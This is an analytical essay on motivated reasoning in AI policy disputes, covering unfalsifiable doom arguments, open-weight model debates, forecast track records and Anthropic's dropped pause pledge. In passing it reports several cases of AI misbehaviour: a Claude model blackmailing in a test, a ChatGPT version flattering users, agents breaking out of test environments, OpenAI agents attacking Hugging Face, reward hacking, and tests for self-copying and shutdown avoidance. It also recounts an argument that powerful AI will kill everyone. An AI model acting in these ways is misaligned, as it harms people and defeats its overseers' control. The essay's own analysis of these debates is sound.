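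The psychologist Thomas Gilovich observed in 1991 that people tend to ask whether they can believe a welcome claim, but whether they must believe an unwelcome one. Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed the difference in 1992 with a fake medical test. They had students dip a strip of paper in saliva and told them that its colour would reveal an enzyme deficiency. The paper never changed colour. Some students believed that this meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. The second group took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

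A lobbyist for an AI company may want a controlled experiment before accepting that a model helps attackers, but accept a customer survey as proof of the model's benefits. A critic who prioritizes present harms may treat three cases of biased hiring software as proof of a pattern, but dismiss three cases of AI agents breaking out of a test environment as anecdotes.

An honest person can also demand more evidence for one claim than another. As the licensing example showed, prior beliefs can justify doubts about an unexpected result. Trust can have a similar effect. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) argues that people who want only the truth may still find their own side more credible, because they infer that those who share their views are more likely to be right. But they are then judging sources by whether they agree with them.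 A fairer method would be to check which sources correctly predicted outcomes that are now known, such as how many companies a state law covered.

Demanding stronger evidence for one conclusion than for its opposite can also be reasonable when one mistake would do more harm than the other. An aviation regulator wants much better evidence that an aircraft is safe than that it is dangerous, because wrongly approving it could kill hundreds of people. A safety advocate can defend a double standard about AI models in the same way. An opponent of regulation can reply that wrongly blocking a useful medical model also leads to deaths. Either defence is legitimate if the person making it states it openly and applies it to every finding, including those that help their opponents.

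The best way to check an advocate for motivated reasoning is to compare how she treats two studies with similar methods and opposite results. If she dismisses one because it had only 150 participants but praises the other, which had 140, her objection was probably not about sample size. When no such pair exists, a critic can describe a study to her without its result and ask whether she would accept its method, so that she commits to an answer before she knows which side it will help.

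### A conclusion that stays fixed while its reasons change

In a 2004 experiment by Michael Norton, Joseph Vandello and John Darley, people chose between a man and a woman for a construction job. One candidate had more education and the other more experience. Participants tended to choose the man whichever advantage he had, and to say that his advantage was the more important one. Each person's explanation sounded reasonable. The pattern appeared only when the researchers compared people who had seen the qualifications assigned to the candidates differently.

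One sign of motivated reasoning is that someone changes their reasons for a position but keeps the position. In disputes about AI, this usually appears over time. For example, an engineer might oppose licensing because safety tests are immature. When the tests improve, she says that regulators are too slow. When a regulator then completes its reviews in a week, she says that licences protect large companies from competition. A listener might suspect that her opposition doesn't depend on any of these reasons.

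But she may have believed all three reasons from the start. Suppose she began with even odds that licensing is a mistake, and each reason was independent of the others and had a likelihood ratio of 3. Together they raise her odds to 27 to 1, or 96%. If one reason fails, her odds should drop to 9 to 1, or 90%. If two fail, they should drop to 3 to 1, or 75%. She can honestly keep her conclusion after losing two of her three reasons, but she should be noticeably less sure of it.

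When an advocate has given three reasons for the same policy, her old articles and speeches can help show whether her position depends on them. They may show whether she gave all three reasons years ago and whether she became less confident when one of them failed. If she added the later reasons only after the earlier ones failed, and was just as certain throughout, her conclusion probably rested on something else.

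Advocates can also change their reasons because the facts have changed. A campaigner who warned about fake news in 2019 and cyberattacks in 2026 may have responded sensibly to what each generation of models could do. Other advocates change their reasons strategically, to suit the audience. A lobbyist who talks about jobs to one senator and China to another has not necessarily deceived herself about either.

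### Claims that no result could count against

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory has to rule out some observations, so that a test could refute it. Bayes' rule gives a more gradual version of this idea. If every possible result is equally likely whether the claim is true or false (a likelihood ratio of 1), no result can count for or against the claim.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares of making such a claim. All three co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims in the long term to enable the automation of all valuable work. They are criticizing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI trained by anything like present methods will have preferences very different from ours and, once it is powerful enough, will kill everyone as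 a side effect of pursuing them.

Yudkowsky and Soares support their theory of "alien drives" with cases such as a Claude model that resorted to blackmail in a test and a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. They give little weight to the friendly behaviour of most chatbots, because developers trained the models to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that anyone's friendliness could be discounted in this way. A coworker who brings in cookies might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. They add that blackmail and flattery are human failings, which suggests human drives rather than alien ones.

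The complaint about friendly behaviour is partly right, because Yudkowsky and Soares cannot count a model's failures on safety tests as evidence and ignore its passes. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of failing a test badly if the theory of alien drives is true, and a 30% chance if it is false. A failure then doubles the odds of the theory, and a pass multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. They could give a pass very little weight if bad failures were rare whether or not the theory is true. With chances of 6% and 3%, a failure still doubles the odds, while a pass multiplies them by about 0.97. But they would then have to accept that bad failures should be rare, and a great many passes would still add up to evidence against the theory.

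Several readers who discussed the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum defended the book. One argued that some dangers may not appear until AI systems are very capable, so a warning about them has to rest on logic. This is a good explanation of why someone might make a claim that nobody can test yet, and it doesn't involve motivated reasoning. But engineers can predict that a bridge will collapse under a load nobody has put on it because they have tested their theory on smaller loads. Barnett and colleagues ask for roughly the same thing, a theory that makes predictions about earlier AI systems, and do not demand a hostile superintelligence as proof.

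Another reader disputed the essay's account of training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which shaped humans to have children but produced people who use contraception. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can adjust only the genome, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network and so gives developers finer control. The reader replied that developers adjust those connections through a simple scoring rule and choose the rule largely by trial and error. Experiments could help settle this disagreement by measuring how closely models' behaviour in new situations follows what their developers trained them to do.

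A correct prediction is to a theory's credit only if rival theories would not have predicted the same thing. One participant in the discussion denied that MIRI deserved any credit for foreseeing how modern models misbehave. People with no theory of alien drives already knew that AI systems exploit badly designed rewards. In a 1998 study, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

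The essay has a similar weakness. Language models learn from human writing, so almost anything bad they do will resemble something a human has done, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against the theory of human drives. Barnett and colleagues also expect developers to find and correct dangerous behaviour as AI gradually improves, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This expectation is hard to test too, because any failure that people survive can count as a problem they had the chance to correct.

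Eight months after the essay appeared, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Yudkowsky and Soares can treat the attack as evidence of goals that nobody intended, while Barnett and colleagues can treat it as one more fault to fix. To learn anything from the next such incident, both sides would have to say in advance how often they expect AI agents to attack outside targets, how serious the attacks will be, and whether the rate will rise or fall as developers respond. Refusing to make any such forecast, even about next year's models, is a clearer sign of motivated reasoning than making one that turns out wrong.

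### The argument over who profits from doom

Much of the discussion on the forum concerned money. Nick Laing found the essay's arguments reasonable but struggled to read them in good faith, because the company the three men run exists to speed up automation. Yarrow Bouchard replied that the same logic applied to MIRI. Bouchard said MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that the donations behind those salaries would probably stop if the two men announced the danger was small.

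Other readers argued about what Soares and Yudkowsky could earn elsewhere. Soares had been a software engineer at Google and Microsoft, so he could probably make more in industry. Yudkowsky has no comparable career to return to, although some readers thought he could earn as much as his current salary by writing. These comparisons matter because a salary gives someone a motive to keep a belief only to the extent that it exceeds what they could earn after changing their mind.

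Yudkowsky said he had received a one-off gift of cryptocurrency, separate from his salary, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He also said he had changed the mission of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) twice. In 2001 he decided that aligning AI with human goals might be a problem, and told the institute's main donor, who had been paying for rapid progress in AI. In the early 2020s he concluded that alignment research would not succeed in time and shifted the institute towards public warnings. The first change is better evidence of independence because he risked losing the donor, whereas the second made his message more alarming, which donors who already feared AI may have welcomed.

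One of the essay's authors conceded that he stood to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky did. But he said he had argued against AI risk in public since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start the company, and could have made more money by keeping quiet. He thought friends and colleagues influence people's beliefs far more than money does. Another reader pointed out that his reply was a better defence against a charge of lying than against one of motivated reasoning. Anthropic's costly delays are likewise a better defence against the first charge than the second.

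By the end, each side had shown that the other had a financial stake, and each had plausibly held its views before acquiring that stake. Bouchard regretted that so few readers had discussed the essay's arguments.

### Denying a problem because of its remedy

In 2014 Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay coined the term "solution aversion" for the tendency to deny a problem when its remedy is unwelcome. In one of their experiments, Americans read a scientific estimate of future global warming and a proposed response. When the response was government regulation, such as a carbon tax, 22% of Republicans agreed that temperatures would rise at least as much as estimated. When the response relied on the free market, 55% agreed. Democrats were about equally likely to accept the estimate either way. Campbell and Kay found a similar effect on the left in an experiment about crime. People who favoured gun control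 played down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

Campbell and Kay varied the remedy at random, so the remedy must have affected what people said about the problem. It may have done so by changing whom they trusted. A Republican who hears a climate warning from someone who wants a carbon tax may suspect that the speaker is exaggerating to get the tax, even if he has no wish to believe that the climate is stable. To separate distrust of the speaker from aversion to the remedy, researchers could have the same neutral source describe the problem to everyone and then assign the remedies at random in front of the participants, so that the remedy reveals nothing about the source.

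People can also see a problem as larger because they like the proposed remedy. This may partly explain the 33-point gap among Republicans, since comparing two remedies cannot show whether reading about regulation lowered belief in warming or reading about the free market raised it. A third group that read about no remedy would help separate the two effects.

Both tendencies are easy to imagine in every camp of the AI dispute. An opponent of regulation may doubt that models can help hackers because he expects that admitting it would lead to licensing. A critic of large technology companies may find estimates of extinction risk more convincing after learning that a pause would stop those companies from building AI. A defence official may overestimate Chinese progress because the remedy is a bigger budget for his department. A developer of open-weight models may exaggerate the danger that a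 few firms will control AI because the remedy is his own product. A safety advocate who wants strict rules on open weights may dismiss that danger because the remedy is the kind of model she wants to restrict.

One sign of motivated reasoning is that an advocate's estimate of a risk depends on whether she likes the proposed remedy. An advocate who says "the risk is real, but this law is a bad way to reduce it" does not show this sign. If an advocate denies the risk, a critic can ask whether she would still deny it if the only remedy were one she liked, such as public money for cyber defence, since her estimate of the risk should not change with the remedy.

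### Two arguments about open-weight models

Two well-known arguments about open-weight models show how these checks work in practice. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 report by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, because anyone could remove the safeguards and nobody could recall the copies. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued against restriction in his 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, saying that open release would spread power more widely, let more people find and fix flaws, and help the United States and its allies stay ahead.

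Meta and the Centre for the Governance of AI both have interests that a critic could mention. Meta saw a commercial advantage in open models, and the Centre has received grants from Coefficient Giving.

Zuckerberg's essay shows suspicious convergence openly, arguing that open-source AI is good for developers, good for Meta and good for the world. Part of this overlap has a sensible explanation. Meta does not make its money by selling access to models, so it loses little by giving them away, and both it and outside developers gain from not depending on a rival's closed system. But that does not explain why the same policy should also be the safest. Seger and colleagues concede more. They accept that open release has brought large benefits for most software and most AI so far, and they would restrict only the most capable models. But they also reach one convenient conclusion, that other ways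 of sharing a model, such as supervised access for researchers, could provide many of the same benefits at less risk. The two texts differ partly because a long research report has more room for concessions than a chief executive's essay.

Zuckerberg demands stronger proof of open models' harms than of their benefits. On harms, he asks whether a model helps people do more damage than they already could with information from the internet. This is the right comparison. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a careful version of it in 2024 and found that most misuse studies had not measured the risk that open models add to existing technology. But Zuckerberg's claim that openness makes AI safer relies heavily on the record of open-source software. An equally strict test would compare the flaws outsiders find in open models with those they find through supervised access. Seger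 and colleagues also rely on analogy and forecasts, because the models that worried them did not exist when they wrote.

Both sides can apply their standards unevenly to later experiments. In the summer of 2025, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of biology laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A defender of open release can cite the first result, and a supporter of restriction can cite the top of that range. Both should ask whether they would trust a trial of the same size if it had favoured their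 opponents, as should LeCun, who accused Anthropic of using questionable studies to shut out open models.

The trial compared AI with no AI, so it provides little evidence about what open release adds. It also used models that are now more than a year old. OpenAI tested the question more directly in August 2025, before it released its gpt-oss open-weight models, by training one of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. That version was still less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and in biology it added only slightly to what other open models could do. OpenAI had an interest in this finding because it wanted to release the models. The finding also applies to only one release, so it cannot show that the next one will be safe.

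Neither argument fits the pattern of keeping a conclusion while changing the reasons for it. Zuckerberg changed his conclusion, writing in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" and citing the new safety concerns that superintelligence would raise. By then Meta was also spending enormous sums to catch up with its rivals, so better evidence and a new commercial interest could both explain the change. One report is not enough to show whether Seger and her co-authors would keep their conclusion if their reasons failed. People who favour restriction have worried in turn about fake news, biological weapons and cyberattacks, but they were often different people talking about different models.

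Each argument contains a claim that is hard to refute. Seger and colleagues argue that some future model will be too dangerous to release, which no safe release today can disprove. Their advice that developers assess each model's risks before release is easier to test, because an assessment could support releasing the model. Zuckerberg expects large institutions with more computing power to be able to hold off smaller attackers by using open models. He gives no date or measure, but researchers could measure this by recording whether defenders repair software flaws before attackers with open models exploit them.

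Solution aversion is the hardest of the five to check because both texts present the danger and the remedy together. Zuckerberg had a reason to see the danger as small, since the obvious remedy would limit Meta's strategy. Seger and colleagues work in AI governance and may have found the danger more convincing because the remedy was more governance. A critic would need to know what each would have said about the danger if the only available remedy had been, for example, better screening by laboratories that make DNA to order, and neither text contains that information.

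Both supporters of restriction and defenders of open release can cite the gap between open and closed models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. By 2026 they were about four months behind. A supporter of restriction can say that anyone will now be able to download a model with any dangerous ability found in a closed one within months, which leaves little time to prepare. A defender of open release can say that one more open model adds little when several others are nearly as good, and that a law in one country will not stop developers in another. Both inferences are reasonable. An advocate would be changing her standard only if she had called a one-year gap decisive and then dismissed a four-month gap when it no longer suited her.

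Zuckerberg's essay shows more of the warning signs, mainly because he concludes that one policy is best for nearly everyone. That is a reason to examine his claim about safety more closely, but it does not strengthen the case for restriction. Kapoor and colleagues ask for the same comparison with existing risks, and Meta's commercial interests cannot explain why. The claim by Seger and colleagues that most needs evidence is that supervised access preserves most of the benefits of openness. Researchers could test it by giving some outside teams a model's weights and others supervised access, then comparing how many flaws each group finds and how much useful work it completes.

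## Tests that could separate sound from motivated advocacy

A critic who spots warning signs in a finished argument still has to guess what the advocate would have said if the evidence had gone the other way, or if someone else had paid her. Tests are meant to reveal this, and they work best when people commit themselves before anyone knows the answer, because a motivated reasoner can explain away almost any result afterwards.

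### Opponents who agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree do research together and agree in advance which results would support each side. A sound reasoner should be willing to name findings that would hurt her case, and should change her mind if the research produces them. A motivated reasoner will prefer tests she expects her case to pass, and will find fault with the others after seeing the results.

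The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran what appears to be the first such project on AI risk in April and May 2023. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 people concerned about AI worked with 11 sceptics for eight weeks. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

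Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over the project, the median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. That narrowed the gap by about a fifth, but many participants attributed their changes to something other than the project's arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

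The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their views on the larger dispute, and wanted ones that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 (roughly 5%).

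Probability theory helps to explain why the figure is so small. A person's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs she expects to hold later. In one of the project's examples, a participant who puts the risk at 25% sees a 20% chance of a result that would lower her estimate to 6.2% and an 80% chance of one that would raise it to 29.7%:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A sceptic's future beliefs must also average out to his present one. If the two people agree about how likely each result is, and their estimates never cross, they should expect the gap between them to be as wide after the test as it is now. A question about 2030 can therefore narrow the expected gap only if they disagree about 2030, and these two groups disagreed mainly about later decades. Both groups thought AI was about 90% likely to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But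 the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that participants similarly failed to converge in a larger tournament that FRI held in 2022. After four months of discussion, neither specialists nor superforecasters had changed the other side's views much. Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if the participants were Bayesians, but less puzzling if they were trying to confirm beliefs that nothing would soon prove wrong. In support of the second explanation, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

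Neither observation is strong evidence of bias. Someone who honestly believes that the danger begins when AI surpasses people has no reason to expect a catastrophe in the next few years. Overestimating other people's worry is more suspicious, but people often use their own view as a guide to what others think, even when they have no wish to be in the majority.

Honest opponents can also respond correctly to the same evidence and end up further apart. At the end of the FRI project, the median concerned participant put the odds of catastrophe at 1 to 4, and the median sceptic put them at about 1 to 832. Suppose both then accept that a new discovery has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of catastrophe. The concerned participant moves to 10 to 4, or 71%, and the sceptic to 10 to 832, or 1.2%. The gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 70. Failure to converge is therefore weak evidence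 of bias. Researchers will have a better test in 2030, when they can check whether participants change their estimates as they said they would.

One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants would assume their peers had learned something important, but participants who wanted to agree with their peers would give the same answer.

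Nobody appears to have repeated the full design since. In November 2025, Eli Lifland and other forecasters who expect rapid and dangerous progress published a list of points on which they agree with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, but the list doesn't test either side's views. Adversarial collaborations in other fields seldom end with one side adopting the other's view either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of participants, about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

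Participants can game a collaboration by proposing cruxes that look risky but are almost certain to be resolved in their favour, or by arguing later about what the result meant. Organisers can also bias it by choosing reasonable people from one side and stubborn people from the other. Letting each side pick its opponents' representatives from a list would make that harder.

### Forecasts recorded in advance

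An unmotivated forecaster's errors should not consistently favour the policy she supports. If wishes distort forecasts, a safety advocate should tend to predict models more dangerous than those that arrive, and an opponent of regulation should tend to predict safer ones. A company executive should tend to predict faster progress and higher sales than occur.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The table compares some of their median forecasts for the end of the year with what happened.

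| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on difficult mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on hacking competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Best score on everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| OpenAI raises its rating for biological and similar risks to "high" | 30% likely | It did |
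| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters underestimated hacking and biological weapons, the two topics they should have overestimated most if fear had inflated their forecasts. They overestimated public concern, an error that would suit campaigners who hope for public support, but that is only one question.

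The AI Futures Project, Lifland's organisation, erred in the other direction. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* imagined AI automating its own development and then becoming superintelligent within a year, a prospect that strengthens the case for slowing down. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best SWE-bench score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with 85% in the scenario, though OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they responded to errors that favoured their cause as sound reasoners should. They preferred the 65% figure, although another way of averaging would have given a more flattering 75% or 84%, and during 2025 they moved their expected dates for powerful AI further into the future.

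Ajeya Cotra, another researcher concerned about AI risk, reports in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, an error that suits sceptics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that now have answers. On four measures of AI progress, including a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%.

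Superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress could reflect motivated scepticism, but their forecasts about climate technology suggest that they expect slow change in general. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters were also less optimistic than experts about cheap green hydrogen, and again closer to the truth. Expecting slow change seems to have made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

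Experts have kept underestimating AI since then. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert on its panel expected the best model of 2026 to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems. GPT-5.2 solved 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the set then had only 15 problems, so the difference was about three problems.

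*Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of the computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals on its panel. However, the leaders of frontier AI companies expected much faster progress than the median expert. They have the most to gain if investors agree with them, but they also see models before anyone else.

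Some of their forecasts are hard to score because the scope is unspecified, which lets the forecaster choose it later. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, without specifying whose code. This did not happen across the software industry, but that October he said it was true inside Anthropic and at several companies it worked with.

Interested parties can also control how a forecasting question resolves. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for the danger of AI persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category in April, so the question was never resolved. Some forecasters announce their successes without a record that anyone can check. When Anthropic weakened its safety policy in 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that people should notice he had been right to call it empty. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling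 Policy v3* quotes him, and one of its readers asked where Yudkowsky had said so beforehand.

These results cover some camps much better than others, because opponents of regulation, defenders of open models and critics who put present harms first have left fewer numerical forecasts to check. But they could make some. An opponent of California's SB 53 could forecast how much the law will cost a typical developer, a defender of open weights could forecast how many serious attacks will use them, and a critic of biased hiring software could forecast how many of the tools will fail an independent audit.

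One year is also too short for this test. If models improve unexpectedly fast, nearly every benchmark forecast will be too low for the same reason. Researchers need several years of forecasts, with different camps answering the same questions. Even a good forecasting record has limited use, because FRI found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and views on long-term risk.

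### Anthropic's pause pledge

A delay that hurts a company tests whether it means what it says. If the company states a condition in advance, outsiders can also see how it responds to evidence by comparing what it promised to do with what it did.

Anthropic published such conditions in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as models gained dangerous abilities. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

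Anthropic kept part of this bargain. In May 2025, it introduced the safeguards its policy required for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, although it was not sure its models had crossed that threshold. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with a version without the pause pledge. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

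A sound reasoner who abandons a condition should be able to point to something she has learned since she set it. A motivated one is more likely to abandon it when it is about to cost her something, and to give reasons that she already had at the start. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

- tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the thresholds
- the political climate had turned against regulation
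- one company could not meet the highest safety requirements alone

Anthropic had learned that the tests were weak. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not confidently claim they were safe, but longer studies had not shown that they were dangerous either. The political climate had also changed since 2023. The third reason was older. Anthropic says it recognised when it wrote the original policy that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company. It had hoped that governments would be coordinating by then.

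Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gives a slightly different explanation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says the main purpose was to fix design flaws, and that the poor outlook for regulation was not a recent discovery. He also says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to meet the expected security standard by then without something like a pause, perhaps for years. The pledge was therefore about to become very expensive to keep. A self-interested company would drop it at that point, but so would one that had honestly concluded that pausing unilaterally would not make the world safer.

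Karnofsky argues that the pledge itself distorted judgement. If crossing a threshold triggers a requirement that nobody can meet, the model's assessors have a strong reason to find that the model has not crossed it. He accepts that vaguer policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but thinks rigid ones can bind a company to actions that do not improve safety.

He also points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. METR's 2023 post on such policies, which he helped to develop, proposed an escape clause that let a company continue if its rivals were rushing ahead, provided it told its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic rewrote its policy without making such a declaration, and Karnofsky now thinks the clause's language was too strong. Some outsiders had understood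 the pledge as firmer. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying he should hold the company to the policy as an explicit commitment.

The new policy replaces some hard commitments with public goals, and Anthropic will grade its own progress towards them. Anthropic also promises regular risk reports, with outside reviewers in some circumstances. Companies can game this kind of test by setting easy goals or by changing them before the deadline. Anthropic's list of policy versions shows three further revisions by the end of May 2026. Some may be minor, but a fair assessor would grade the company against the February version.

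### What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked governments to do

The companies' positions on regulation have changed as well.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Asks the Senate for an agency to license powerful models | Asks the Senate for regulation and adopts its pause pledge |
| 2024 | Opposes California's SB 1047 | Withholds support for SB 1047 unless it is amended, then says the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" |
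| 2025 | Calls mandatory approval before release "disastrous" and does not back SB 53 | Backs SB 53 |
| 2026 | Proposes outside evaluators who cannot stop a deployment | Drops the pause pledge and drafts a bill that would let the government block some models |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave both the 2023 and the 2025 testimony. Evidence that the models had become safer cannot explain his change of position, because OpenAI raised its own ratings of its models' cyber and biological risks during 2025. Evidence about the downsides of delay might explain it, because the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that performed nearly as well as the leading American ones. Altman had warned at the 2023 hearing that regulation could let China move faster, so he did not invent this reason later.

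OpenAI's interests had changed too. In 2023 it had a clear lead, and a licence might have protected it from new competitors. Two years later it had strong rivals, more to lose from a delayed release, and a White House that disliked regulation. Its annualised revenue rose from about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024 to about $20 billion a year later. A critic who thinks Altman changed his mind because of money and a defender who thinks it was because of China would both have predicted his testimony. It could also have been strategic advocacy aimed at a new administration. According to The Decoder, when SB 53 became law OpenAI said it could "live with it", which suggests that its objections to state rules were not absolute.

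Anthropic has moved towards rules that apply to everyone while loosening the rule that applied only to itself. This makes sense if the danger depends on what all developers do, which GovAI identifies as the company's main justification for the 2026 policy. It also makes commercial sense, because a company loses customers to its rivals if it pauses alone but not if they all pause. The two explanations predict different responses if Congress were to propose a rule that reduced the danger but cost Anthropic more than its competitors. The company's response to that bill would be better evidence than its support for rules that both reduce the danger and suit its business.

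### The same person in a different job

Comparing the same people's views before and after they change employers removes some of the differences between those who choose different careers. No published study appears to have done this for AI experts' policy views. In research on credit ratings, Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in 2016 that analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated gave those companies inflated ratings before they moved. A survey that first questioned the engineer in her last month at the university might therefore miss an influence that had already begun.

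Karnofsky's career illustrates the difficulty. He helped to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and then spent about a year pushing for looser commitments. His position seems to have changed after he took the job, but the escape clause shows that he had accepted some flexibility earlier, and his relationship with Daniela Amodei predates Anthropic. Readers on LessWrong disagreed about whether his views had changed. One found his comments consistent over time, while another thought they conflicted with a report he had written in favour of "if-then" commitments.

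Researchers could learn more by asking about several policies, including some that the new job doesn't help a person understand. An engineer at an AI company learns a lot about safety tests but very little about antitrust law. If she becomes more sceptical of licences because tests are unreliable, she may have learned something. If she also becomes keener to let AI companies coordinate their prices, her new knowledge of testing cannot explain that change. Researchers would need to compare her with someone who declined a similar offer, since events in the news might have changed both their minds.

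People can defeat this test by keeping quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had earned. Former employees' public statements from that time are therefore a poor guide to what they thought. Confidential surveys that start before anyone accepts a job would avoid much of the problem.

### The same proposal under a different name

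In *Who Said or What Said?* (2023), Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang tested whether economists judge a statement by its content or by its author. They showed 2,425 economists in 19 countries short passages by prominent economists, and randomly attached a mainstream name, a name from outside the mainstream, or no name to each. Participants agreed less when a less mainstream name replaced a mainstream one. Yet 82% of them had said that people should judge a statement only by its content.

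Agreement also fell when no name was given, so the result may reflect the prestige of mainstream economists more than hostility towards their critics. Deferring to a respected author can be reasonable, but economists with relevant expertise should need to do so less. Javdani and Chang found that the names affected experts and non-experts to a similar degree, and that the effect varied with participants' politics. They regard this as evidence of bias. A sceptic could answer that economists with different politics also honestly disagree about who is reliable.

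A test on AI governance could attribute the same paragraph in favour of licensing to Anthropic, a start-up association, a civil rights group or nobody. A sound reasoner might trust some of these sources more than others on facts she cannot check. But the attribution should not change her judgement of whether the paragraph's conclusion follows from its premises, or whether a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover a particular model. A motivated reasoner would find more errors when the paragraph is attributed to an opponent.

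The researchers would need to write the paragraph themselves, because experts would recognise a famous text. They would also need to tell participants afterwards that the names were false. A participant who guesses the purpose can give every version the same score. In Thaler's design, the message carries no information about its source, so an honest person should not change her trust in that source. This test is harder to fake because participants may not notice that the message is uninformative.

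### Stating the other side's case

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test" in 2011. A person answers questions as if she held her opponent's view, and judges try to tell her answers from those of real believers. An opponent of AI licensing would pass if supporters could not tell her case for it from their own. A motivated reasoner who has only looked for flaws in that case should find this difficult.

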